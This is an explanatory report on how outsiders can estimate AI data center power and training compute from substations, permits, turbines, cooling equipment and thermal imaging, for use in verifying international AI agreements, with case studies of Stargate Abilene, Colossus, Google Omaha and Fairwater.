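# Power, cooling and network footprints as evidence of AI training capacity

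## What does an AI training site need, and what could an outsider infer from it?

An AI training site is a data center, or a campus of several, where thousands of specialized chips work together to produce an AI model. The chips need electricity, cooling (because nearly all of that electricity turns into heat) and a network to pass data among themselves as they work. Much of the equipment for this stands outdoors, including substations, generators, and rows of fans or cooling towers. Someone with satellite images and public records can therefore estimate how much electricity a site can draw and, with some further assumptions, how much training it could carry out. Researchers already make these estimates to follow the industry, and governments may come to want them for checking whether a rival is keeping to an agreed limit on AI development.

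The biggest sites need so much power that they are hard to hide. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment in November 2026. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should pass 2,200 megawatts in 2028.

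### What happens in a training run

A language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. A training run is the computation that produces those numbers. The chips take a batch of text, compute the model's predictions, compare them with the actual text, calculate how to change each parameter to reduce the error, make those changes and move on to the next batch. Once training ends, the developer can run the model to answer users, which is called inference. The same chips can do both training and inference.

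The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier runs, those behind the most capable models, at around 10^26 FLOP. If every person on Earth did one operation per second, a run of that size would take about 400 million years. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of hardware.

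These figures show why a run needs so many chips at once. Nvidia's H100, the field's standard reference chip, has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Running constantly at that speed, one H100 would take about 1,600 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. A hundred thousand of them would take six days at peak speed, but a few weeks in practice, because chips in a real run reach only part of their peak.

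Chips that share a training run must exchange data. In the most common arrangement, each group of chips processes its own slice of the batch and calculates its own corrections to the model's parameters, called gradients. The groups must combine their gradients before starting the next batch, which for a large model means exchanging corrections to hundreds of billions of parameters. Inference needs less communication, since a small group of chips can hold a whole copy of the model and send out only text. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a safeguard based on this difference. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal links, but their links to the outside would be fast enough only for text and too slow for gradients. They also warn that progress in distributed training, where separate data centers act as one,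 makes such limits less effective.

Chips do no mechanical work and store no energy, so the electricity they use becomes heat. *Can an AI Chatbot Help Heat Your House?*, by Umland, Goetzler and colleagues, accordingly treats nearly all the electrical energy that computing equipment consumes as heat to remove. A hall with 100 megawatts of servers therefore produces about 100 megawatts of heat. Its cooling equipment must roughly match that output, which gives an outsider a second way to estimate how much power the servers use.

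### Units of power and computing

Megawatts (MW) measure how fast a site uses energy, and megawatt-hours (MWh) measure how much it uses in total. A site that draws 100 MW for a full day uses 2,400 MWh, about as much as 83,000 average American households use in a day. A site's power capacity limits how fast it can compute, while its total energy use is evidence of how much computing it has done.

IT power is the electrical capacity needed to run the chips, the servers around them, and the network switches. Facility power covers the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Epoch AI's *Methodology* separates two versions. Ordinary PUE compares energy use over a period. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025, so for every 100 MWh that reached the computers, the company used another 9 MWh on everything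 else. Peak PUE compares capacities and is usually higher, because the cooling plant must handle the hottest day of the year. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence, so 100 MW of IT power would mean 120 or 140 MW of facility power.

Epoch AI estimates that at a typical site with recent Nvidia servers, a server draws 1.53 times the power of its AI chips, all the IT equipment draws 1.14 times the power of the servers, and the facility draws 1.4 times the power of the IT equipment. The facility therefore draws about 2.44 times the power of its AI chips, so about 41% of its power reaches them.

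Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert computing capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A site with 10,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, has 20,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion matters because computing capacity per megawatt varies widely. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives that Nebraska site about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW for 2028, more than four times the computing capacity on two thirds more power.

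A compute threshold is a quantity above which a law or agreement imposes duties or prohibitions. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that drafters can state the threshold in FLOP or in FLOP/s, and that the choice changes what an inspector has to establish. A training run of 10^26 FLOP violates a limit of 10^25 FLOP wherever it takes place and however long it lasts. If the limit is instead 10^18 FLOP/s, about 500 H100s in one cluster exceed it even when idle. (Both limits are illustrative; actual proposals differ by orders of magnitude.) Power evidence suits a FLOP/s limit better, because that kind of limit applies to the equipment rather than to what the equipment did.

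### The chain of inference

An outsider has to work through six quantities to infer a training run from a substation. This example uses an imaginary site with a 140 MW power supply.

1. Grid connection and generators. Satellite images show substations, backup generators and any gas turbines on the site, and permits often state their capacity. Here they point to 140 MW.
2. Facility power. The supply sets a ceiling on what the site can draw, but the owner may have built in spare capacity or left room for later buildings. The outsider has to judge how much of it the present buildings need. Suppose they need all of it.
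3. IT power. Dividing 140 MW by an assumed peak PUE of 1.4 leaves 100 MW. It is also possible to start at this link, by estimating the heat that the visible cooling equipment can remove.
4. Number of chips. If each chip has a rated power of 1,000 watts, and the rest of the IT equipment raises that by a factor of 1.74, the site has room for about 57,000 chips. No satellite can identify a chip through a roof. Epoch AI usually infers the type from its estimates of which company owned which chips when the building opened.
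5. Peak FLOP/s. The manufacturer's data sheet supplies the speed. At 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip the site reaches 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 116,000 H100-equivalents. This is the firmest step in the chain, provided that the chip type is right and everyone means the same numerical precision.
6. FLOP completed in a run. This is peak speed multiplied by running time and by utilization, the share of the peak that becomes useful arithmetic. With a utilization of one third, the site would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days.

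So an outsider can observe the first link and the cooling that leads into the third, and can use ratios from other sites to estimate the links in between. For the last link, an outsider has to guess almost everything, including how long the run lasted, how well the software used the chips, and whether the site was training a single model. Epoch AI points out that a data center can run many workloads in parallel or divide its capacity among several customers.

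Errors multiply along the chain. Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power, the third step, are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. If the IT power figure and two later steps were each off by a factor of 1.4 in the same direction, the final figure would be off by a factor of about 2.7.

Large AI data centers also typically use only 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI. An electricity meter reading would show a site's actual power use, but not which chips it runs or what work they do. This chain of inference is therefore most useful for setting an upper limit on what a site can do. A 5 MW site cannot do the work of a 500 MW site with similar chips, but the larger site may never be used to train a frontier model.

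The arithmetic leaves out the network. Fifty-seven thousand chips have the same combined peak speed with or without fast links between them, but without those links they may be unable to train one model together efficiently. Most of the cable for these links is inside the building.

### Energy monitoring among the proposed verification methods

Interest in verifying compliance with limits on AI has grown during 2026. In July, Fortune (2026) reported a statement by researchers at AI companies that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace progress at the frontier. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). The plan's third step is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, and Amodei explicitly warns that compliance would be difficult to verify. *US-China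 Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues 2026) examines the two countries that matter most here and concludes that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

Most of these schemes rely on computing hardware because data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes computing power as something physical that outsiders can detect, count and restrict. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls a large frontier run "a reasonably visible industrial event" that can leave evidence before the model is finished. He adds that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, and the visible evidence does not show which of these it is serving.

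Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten methods by the cooperation they require. Some need the suspected state to admit inspectors, and others need rules about how manufacturers build chips. Remote sensing and energy monitoring need neither. Arms-control specialists call such methods national technical means, because a state can use them without the other side's permission. For energy monitoring, the paper proposes either obtaining grid data through espionage or using devices that measure activity on the grid. Wasil and colleagues expect that a reasonably accurate figure for the energy reaching a data center would give a reasonable estimate of the FLOP it completed, though perhaps only well enough to expose large violations.

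That expectation is reasonable if the verifier already knows which chips the site uses. For any other site, the conversion depends on the fourth and sixth links above, where the verifier has to assume most of the answer. The precedent they offer is also only loosely comparable. Economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. That method can cast doubt on a national total, but it can't distinguish one electricity user from another.

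Even so, the methods are popular. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or their verification, and found that six included satellite surveillance and five included monitoring of power consumption.

### Sizing a known site and finding an unknown one

A verifier could use power evidence for two tasks. The first is to estimate how much computing a known site holds. Suppose a government declares 20,000 chips at the 140 MW site above, where the chain gives 57,000. An error of a factor of 1.4 would not explain the difference, so even this rough estimate gives the verifier good grounds to ask for an explanation. There may be an innocent one, such as a half-empty hall.

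In the second task, the verifier has to search a whole country for a site that its owner has not declared, and a mistake means a missed site or a false alarm. The necessary precision depends on how small a violating site could be, which can be estimated by working the chain backwards from training compute to facility power. With the same chips and utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over six months needs only about 12 MW of facility power, and a run of 10^25 FLOP over the same period needs a little over 1 MW. Spreading a run over a longer period allows a smaller site, and small sites resemble ordinary buildings.

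Views on how easily outsiders could find an AI data center depend mainly on its size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large ones are. For smaller ones, the treaty's international technical body would coordinate oversight of each country's efforts to gather its chips into monitored facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says satellite and infrared images could help find hidden sites, especially where inspectors can then visit a suspect building. Koopmanschap and Barten think that as thresholds fall, detecting hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail. Wasil and colleagues mention that an owner could also hide a site by building it underground, placing it inside a power plant, or pumping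 its waste heat into a large body of water.

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a verifier could count the chips as they leave the factory and track them afterwards. A chip would stay on record even if its owner put it in a small or well-disguised site. The verifier would then use power evidence mostly to check declared sites, and would search for undeclared ones as a backstop in case some chips escaped the count.

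## What do substations, generators and permits show about a site's power?

To check a declared site, a verifier would start with its electricity supply. A site's "power" can mean any of four figures, which often differ widely. Requested power is the amount a developer has asked the utility or grid operator for. Contracted power is the amount the utility has agreed to supply. Installed power is the amount the equipment on the site can carry or generate, and drawn power is the amount the site uses at a given moment. Satellite images are mainly evidence of installed power. The other figures come from paperwork and meters.

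### From requested power to drawn power

Requests for power can far exceed what a grid has ever supplied. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, keeps a list of large customers that want to connect. Their requests total an estimated 474 GW, as reported in August (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), and about nine tenths of that is for data centers. The system's record peak demand is 85.5 GW (Butler, 2026, *ERCOT Operations*).

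Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* breaks down an earlier total, from April 2026:

| Stage of the request | GW |
|---|---|
| Developer had submitted no engineering studies | 321 |
| ERCOT was reviewing the studies | 93.7 |
| Studies had met ERCOT's requirements | 22 |
| ERCOT had approved the connection, but the site was not operating | 3.2 |
| Site was operating | 5.9 |
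| Total | 445.8 |

About 1.3% of the requested power was in operation. Developers file requests years ahead, some projects never get financing, and the same project can appear more than once. Contracts are better evidence than requests. The utility AEP Texas reports 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030, and its criteria include proof of financial commitment and control of the land, but it warns that the dates depend on available resources.

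A request mostly gives a verifier a lead to a location and an owner. In August the governor of Texas ordered an audit that goes further, covering each project's ownership, expected power and water use, on-site generation and cooling technology. The state can refuse to connect projects that fall short. *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) reported the next step a month later. An ordinary regulator is thus collecting much the same information that an inspector would want in a declaration, for reasons unrelated to limits on AI.

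Even an approved connection is a poor guide to how much power a site uses. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) lists 9,042 MW of large loads with approval to draw power. The sum of their individual monthly peaks was 3,883 MW, or 43% of the approved total. The slide dates the peaks to March 2025, which looks like a misprint for 2026. These loads include cryptocurrency mines as well as data centers.

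*Predicting the Unpredictable*, by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, used meter readings to compare the load at 54 Texas sites with each site's approved connection. On average, the highest load grew for a year or two and then levelled off at 40–50% of the approved amount. The peak on an ordinary day was only about 20% of that amount, rising to 30% after five years. But only six of the sites were AI sites, and the growth pattern comes from sites with at least four and a half years of records, which must have opened by early 2021. A new AI campus probably fills its connection faster, because IT hardware makes up about two thirds of the capital cost by Epoch AI's estimate, and the owner loses a lot of money by leaving it idle.

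These readings bear on Epoch AI's claim that large AI sites draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, for which it gives no data or calculation. One way to test the claim is to split that percentage into two ratios, peak draw divided by capacity and average draw divided by peak draw. The second ratio is called the load factor. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by a data-center developer, puts it at 80–90% for data centers. With that load factor, a site would have to peak at roughly 75–90% of its capacity for Epoch AI's range to hold.

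That is plausible for a full AI site, because designers must allow for every chip running at its rated power on the hottest day, but it is too high for a site that is still filling up. The Texas percentages are lower partly because they compare load with the approved connection, which may cover buildings that have not been built yet. If a verifier learned that a finished site drew 90 MW on average, Epoch AI's range would imply a capacity of 112 to 150 MW.

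### Substations

A substation takes electricity from high-voltage transmission lines and lowers the voltage for use on the site. The combined rating of its transformers limits how much the site can draw from the grid. From above, a substation in the United States usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. Epoch AI notes that in China and some other countries, the equipment often sits inside a rectangular building with only the cables showing. When the equipment is enclosed, an analyst can see that the site has a grid connection but cannot count the transformers.

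Even when a substation is in the open, its rating usually has to come from a document, such as a contractor's description of the project. The rating can exceed what the site needs, since owners often install a spare transformer in case one fails, or build for later phases. A substation is also a poor clue to how far along a data center is. At Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas that OpenAI uses, the first substation dates from 2022, two years before crews began clearing land for the data center. The second was still unfinished in January 2026, when two of the eight buildings were already running.

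### Gas turbines and batteries

Many developers don't want to wait years for a grid connection, so they generate electricity on site, which is called behind-the-meter power. Most of it comes from gas turbines. Each turbine model has a rated output, so an analyst who can identify the model can count the turbines and calculate their total capacity. A Solar SMT-130, for example, is rated at about 16.5 MW.

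The count does not show whether the turbines are the main supply, a supplement to the grid or a backup, and their role can change. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes Abilene as relying on gas at first and connecting to the grid to scale up. In *Stargate Abilene*, Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data-center projects, expects the turbines to become backup once the full grid connection is live. Adding turbine capacity to substation capacity would then count the same load twice.

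Batteries can lead to a similar mistake. They store electricity and can cover a short gap or smooth out a surge, but they add nothing to the supply over a day. Their power is also hard to estimate from aerial images, because two units of the same size can differ depending on how quickly the owner has set them up to discharge. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* gives 324 MW for 168 Tesla Megapacks in May 2025 (1.9 MW per unit), and about 120 MW for the 119 at the same site a year later (1.0 MW per unit).

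### Backup generators and air permits

Most data centers keep diesel generators for when the main supply fails. From above, they look like rectangular units in a row beside the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks. Diesel exhaust is a pollutant, so in the United States the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Plans for one of the data centers in Amazon's Project Rainier, built for Anthropic, include 238 emergency generators. Permit applications may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

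The generator permit is perhaps the most useful evidence in this section because it gives a number before there is anything to photograph. The total generator capacity it lists is often close to the site's peak load, since the generators have to carry that load in an outage. Spare units can push the total higher. A larger error arises when owners install much less backup than the peak load, which Epoch AI finds increasingly common at the largest AI sites. One reason may be that training can tolerate an interruption better than a service with users waiting. Estimating load from the permit would therefore give too low a figure for these sites, which are the ones that matter most.

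Diesel generators are unlikely to be a US site's main power supply, because the Clean Air Act imposes much heavier permitting requirements on facilities that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale diesel generators could reach that threshold within a few hours.

Permits describe plans, which can change. Crusoe, the developer of Abilene, cut another Texas project from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Local governments also differ in what they publish, and permits may not be available outside the United States. A recent image of installed equipment is better evidence than a permit of what exists today, though the megawatt estimate from it is less precise. According to Epoch AI, free satellite images arrive about every three days but are too coarse for counting equipment, and sharper ones are sporadic.

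### Stargate Abilene

Abilene, where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle, is a good test of these methods because so much evidence about it is public. Epoch AI collected six estimates of facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy. Its methodology describes the six only in groups, with some taken from direct reports of power capacity and others from its models of cooling equipment and chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists three of its sources on the site: Crusoe's 2024 impact report, the air permit application for the first two buildings, and a project profile by the contractor Mortensen with details of the substations.

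The calculations below use published figures for the site to partly reconstruct the spread. They may not match Epoch AI's six, but they show how estimates can differ this much.

| Evidence | Calculation | Facility power per building |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe's figure of 103 MW of IT power per building | multiply by a peak PUE of 1.4 | 144 MW |
| 50,000 chips per building, rated at about 1,200 watts | multiply by 2.44 for servers, other IT equipment and cooling | 146 MW |
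| Substations of 200 MW and 1 GW | divide by 8 buildings | 150 MW |
| Gas plant of 360 MW | divide by the first 2 buildings | 180 MW |

The first two rows agree closely but are hardly independent, because Crusoe presumably sized the buildings for that number of chips and both rows use the same assumption about cooling. The substation row assumes that Crusoe built no spare capacity. The last row is high, perhaps because a gas plant needs reserve turbines in case one breaks down, or because Crusoe meant the plant to serve later buildings too. That is a good reason to prefer a figure near the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

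For Abilene's eight buildings, the estimates range from about 1,110 to 1,520 MW, so the highest is 1.37 times the lowest. Epoch AI's preferred figure is 1,176 MW. This is a fairly small error, but Abilene is an easy case because the developer, the chip owner and the contractor have all published details.

Turbine orders are weaker evidence. Crusoe ordered 29 turbines of one model, totaling nearly 1 GW, without announcing where they would go. Cleanview suggests that most or all of them could be for Abilene, because adding 180 MW of another model brings the total to the planned 1.2 GW. The match may be a coincidence, and by January 2026 Crusoe had finished only the 360 MW in the permit.

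The permit did give early warning of that plant. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* puts the filing five months before Stargate's public announcement, with approval six days later. Cleanview's page on the site dates the filing to January 2025, the month of the announcement. Even if the later date is right, the filing was available a year before the turbines were complete.

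Dating the start of operation proved harder than estimating the size. In March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in satellite images, with their power and cooling equipment in place, and Epoch AI put their start at April 1. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that this implied only Buildings 1 and 2 were running, so Epoch AI moved the start of the other two to late May. Until that correction, its estimate of the site's operating capacity had been double the actual figure, a much larger error than the disagreement over power per building. One visible clue was that fewer cars were parked outside the two new buildings than outside the old ones.

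The delays at Abilene continued. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that the site would pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026, but in September Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or about 880 MW at 147 MW each. Oracle gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI now expects them in early November, based on how long Building 3 took.

Company statements seldom specify whether they mean IT power or facility power. Epoch AI read Oracle's 200 MW as IT power, equivalent to about 300 MW for the whole facility. A reader who took it as facility power would have underestimated the site's power by a third. Epoch AI's notes also describe the 200 MW substation as enough for the first two buildings, but those buildings need 147 MW each, or 294 MW in total. Either the gas turbines supplied the rest, or the note compares the substation's rating with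 IT power alone.

### Colossus 1

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set up its Colossus 1 data center in a former appliance factory in Memphis. Utilities had told the company that a sufficient grid connection would take years, so it brought in mobile gas generators. According to Ostrovsky, this put a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. It started up in September 2024.

A document from the Memphis utility shows that in May 2025 the site was receiving 150 MW from the grid and xAI had requested another 150 MW. Anyone relying on the utility's records would have taken 150 MW as the most the site could draw, because those records did not include the turbines. The permit would have helped, but it covered only 15 turbines (about 248 MW at 16.5 MW each), and aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak. The photographs are the best of the three sources here, though a count does not show how many turbines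 were running at once or whether all were the same model.

Cleanview judged from satellite images that by May 2026 xAI had completed a second substation, bringing the grid supply to 300 MW, and still had 12 turbines with a combined capacity of about 198 MW. The grid and turbines together could supply roughly 500 MW, more than three times the figure in the utility's records a year earlier. Some of that capacity is probably reserve, so 500 MW is an upper limit on the site's load, which may be much lower.

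xAI removed temporary turbines as the substations came online, so at least part of the extra 150 MW it requested from the grid replaced electricity that the site was already generating. An analyst who mistook the whole request for an expansion might add tens of thousands of chips to the estimate. Grid draw at such a site can rise sharply without any new chips. The owner can also add chips without changing the grid connection, by adding turbines to power them.

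A permit can give a completely wrong count of the generators working at a site. In May 2026, xAI's Colossus 2 had no utility power, and the company had installed none of the 41 generators in its permit. The site was running on trailer-mounted turbines, which Mississippi's regulator exempts from permitting for up to a year, though environmental lawyers dispute the exemption. A verifier therefore needs recent images as well as documents for a site that generates its own power. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to judge whether a data center is operating, and thermal images could also help distinguish running turbines from idle ones.

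## What does the cooling equipment show?

Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment without knowing where the electricity comes from, because the heat has to leave the building whether the supply is a substation or a turbine on a trailer. Epoch AI starts its estimates from this equipment, then checks them against permits and company statements.

### How heat leaves the building

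Data centers that do not run AI commonly use about 10 kW per rack (a cabinet of servers), so large fans and air conditioning can cool them. Nvidia's NVL72 rack fits 72 AI chips onto about half a square meter of floor and uses more than 100 kW. Air carries heat too poorly to cool such a rack, so modern AI data centers use liquid, as Epoch AI explains. A coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and absorbs their heat. A heat exchanger then passes the heat to a separate water loop, which carries it out of the computer hall.

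Three common types of outdoor equipment release the heat from that water:

| Equipment | How it works | What it looks like from above |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporative cooling tower | Chillers, usually indoors, work like refrigerators and move the heat into a second water loop. Some of that water evaporates in the tower, which cools the rest. | Rectangular blocks in rows or clusters, with large round fan openings |
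| Air-cooled chiller | The refrigeration unit stands outdoors, and fans pull air over its hot coils. | Rows of container-like boxes, each with a grid of small fans |
| Dry cooler | Fans pull air over coils that carry the warm water, without refrigeration or evaporation. | Large arrays of fans beside the building or on its roof |

Epoch AI's site pages list some dry coolers as "air-cooled condensers". Dry coolers may become more common, because NVIDIA expects liquid-cooled sites to run on warmer water, which reduces or removes the need for chillers in many climates. Dry designs also save water, but according to Data Center Frontier's *Tech Explainer*, they may need more electricity for fans or compressors in the hottest weather.

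An analyst needs sharp images to tell these types apart. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends a resolution of 50 cm per pixel or better for most data-center equipment, and better than 30 cm for the small fans on chillers. Backup generators also look like rows of boxes, but they have no fans on top. A warehouse can be as large as a data hall, but it usually has trucks and loading bays around its edges instead of cooling equipment.

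### Epoch AI's cooling model

Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts a unit's capacity from features that an analyst can measure in an image: the type of equipment, the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. The site's IT power then follows:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

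Dividing cooling capacity by the cooling overhead gives IT power, and multiplying IT power by the peak PUE gives facility power. The overhead accounts for the heat that power supplies and lighting give off inside the building. Epoch AI places total cooling capacity between IT power and facility power, so the overhead must lie between 1 and the peak PUE. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* gives a rule of thumb that cooling takes 60–80% of the electricity that does not go to IT equipment. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that leaves 8 to 16 MW of other heat for every 100 MW of IT power, so the overhead would be roughly 1.1. An analyst who counted 55 chillers of 2 MW each would then estimate 110 MW of cooling, 100 MW of IT power and 140 MW of facility power.

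### Google Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the model with a building at Google's Omaha site. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, and the model puts their total capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit gives the capacity in different units, as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute make one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

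144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. This is slightly weaker confirmation than it looks, because the permit states a water flow, and converting it to heat assumes the towers cool the water by 10°F (5.6°C). If the real drop were 12°F, the same flow would carry away about 254 MW of heat.

Estimating IT power from cooling capacity is harder. At the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for Google, 210.5 MW of cooling should correspond to at least 175 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's figure for each Omaha building is only 79 MW. Google may have installed spare towers, or the seven towers may serve more than one building or cool ordinary servers as well as AI chips. A verifier with only the image would have measured the towers almost perfectly and still put the building's IT power at more than twice Epoch AI's figure.

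### The size of the errors

How much heat a unit removes depends on how fast its fans turn, how hot the water is and how warm the air is. An ordinary satellite image shows none of these. According to manufacturers' specifications, the true capacity can therefore be anywhere from half to double the model's prediction.

Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. For other sites, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of a different reference value, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips.

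Those percentages probably overstate the model's accuracy. The largest error was higher at first, and Epoch AI then tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, so the error at a new site could easily be larger. Epoch AI's general margin of a factor of 1.4 is a better guide for new sites. It turns an estimate of 100 MW into a range of 71 to 140 MW, with a one in five chance that the true figure is outside it.

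Colossus 2, xAI's second site in the Memphis area, provides another check. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counts 121 air-cooled chillers in September 2025, enough to support 200 MW. The company's securities filing gives "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power" for the first group of chips. Epoch AI takes this to mean the servers alone, which makes 239 MW of IT power, so the estimate from the chillers was about 16% low. For June 2026, the estimate from the cooling equipment was about 850 MW of IT power, 10% below the 946 MW implied by the filing. Both errors are well within a factor of 1.4. However, Epoch AI had the filing when it published the comparison, so the test was not blind.

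A site can also run more computers than its permanent cooling can support. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will have about 1,390 MW of cooling capacity and 1,531 MW of IT power in early 2027, and assumes that mobile coolers will make up the difference. A verifier who treated the permanent cooling as a strict upper limit would miss the extra computers.

Sites with mixed cooling equipment are even harder to estimate. Colossus 1 has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for the site range from roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

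### Fairwater Wisconsin and Amazon's buildings

The worst known error came from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook the large fans for evaporative cooling towers, so its model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers. Lockwood describes them as closed-loop dry coolers on two "fins" beside the building.

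Mistaking one type for the other matters so much because evaporating water removes far more heat than dry air does. Each fan on the Omaha towers accounts for about 15 MW. Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 m) across, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*. If all of them serve the first building, each handles about 2 MW, even though they are larger than the Omaha fans.

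Later estimates for the site were also much lower. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected around a gigawatt for each building, but warned that the Fairwater figures were more speculative than its others. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the first building 369 MW of IT power, which would be about 440 MW of total facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. The page lists satellite images, company disclosures and regulatory filings among the evidence for this estimate, but not the cooling model.

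Estimates based on visible cooling equipment could also understate capacity at Amazon's sites. Amazon's standard data-center building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, the company's own AI accelerators. Epoch AI leaves these buildings out of its cooling model but can recognize them by their shape. It found a site in Madison County, Mississippi, by comparing the buildings there with an Amazon data center in Indiana. This method relies on a company using a standard design, so it doesn't work for an owner who wants to avoid notice. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

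Cooling equipment is also less distinctive at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect cooling towers or large chiller plants at a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which gives off about 10 MW of heat, but not at one with 1,000.

### Signs that a site is running

Installed cooling equipment is evidence of capacity, but a finished building may stand idle for months. Ordinary satellite images are poor at showing whether a building is in use, because little changes outside once construction ends. Analysts often have to infer the start date from the construction record. Epoch AI treated the first Omaha building as operational in April 2024 because its roof had been complete for six months and its outdoor equipment had looked complete for five. Similar reasoning dated the start of two Abilene buildings too early.

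Moving fans are better evidence, but an analyst needs video, usually from a drone, to see them turn. Evaporative towers can also produce a visible plume of vapor in cool, damp weather. The lack of a plume proves little, since the vapor may be invisible on a warm day, and dry coolers and air-cooled chillers don't normally evaporate water.

Exhaust is another clue at sites that generate their own electricity. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite to track rising pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2. The instrument takes hourly readings over the United States, but each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 km, so the method suits large plants with no other major polluters nearby.

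Thermal cameras can detect the heat from a data center. SynMax, which sells monitoring of energy projects, flies them over data centers on drones and compares the results with an industry database. SynMax's *Still Cold* (2026) describes two flights, in March and June, over a site in Vineland, New Jersey, where the database listed two 50 MW units as operational. The first unit's rooftop coolers were installed but uniformly cold, and the only warm surfaces were those heated by the sun. The second unit was still under construction and had no cooling equipment.

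The database can also list a start date that is too late. SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* (2026) reports drone observations of a 52 MW unit at Red Oak, Texas, running in January 2026, more than a month before its listed start. Two neighboring units were complete but idle.

These results are persuasive evidence of whether a building is on or off. SynMax's figures for how much heat a building gives off are less reliable. SynMax gives a range of 50 to 170 MW for a 50 MW data center, depending on PUE, but 170 MW would require a PUE of 3.4. At a PUE of 1.4, the site would draw 70 MW and could not give off more heat than that for long.

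A flight over Fairwater in August 2026 came closer to measuring load. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) found some sections of a hall's cooling array warm and others near air temperature, and concluded that the hall was running at partial load. The flight was around midday, when sunshine also warms idle equipment and reduces the contrast. Microsoft had declared a second hall operational, but it gave no strong signal because its coolers are mounted on the sides of the building, where an overhead camera has no large surface to measure.

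The same flight did not show how big the site is. SynMax lists the two halls at 114 MW combined, less than a third of the 369 MW Epoch AI gives for the first building, and the warm coolers are consistent with either figure.

### Infrared images from satellites

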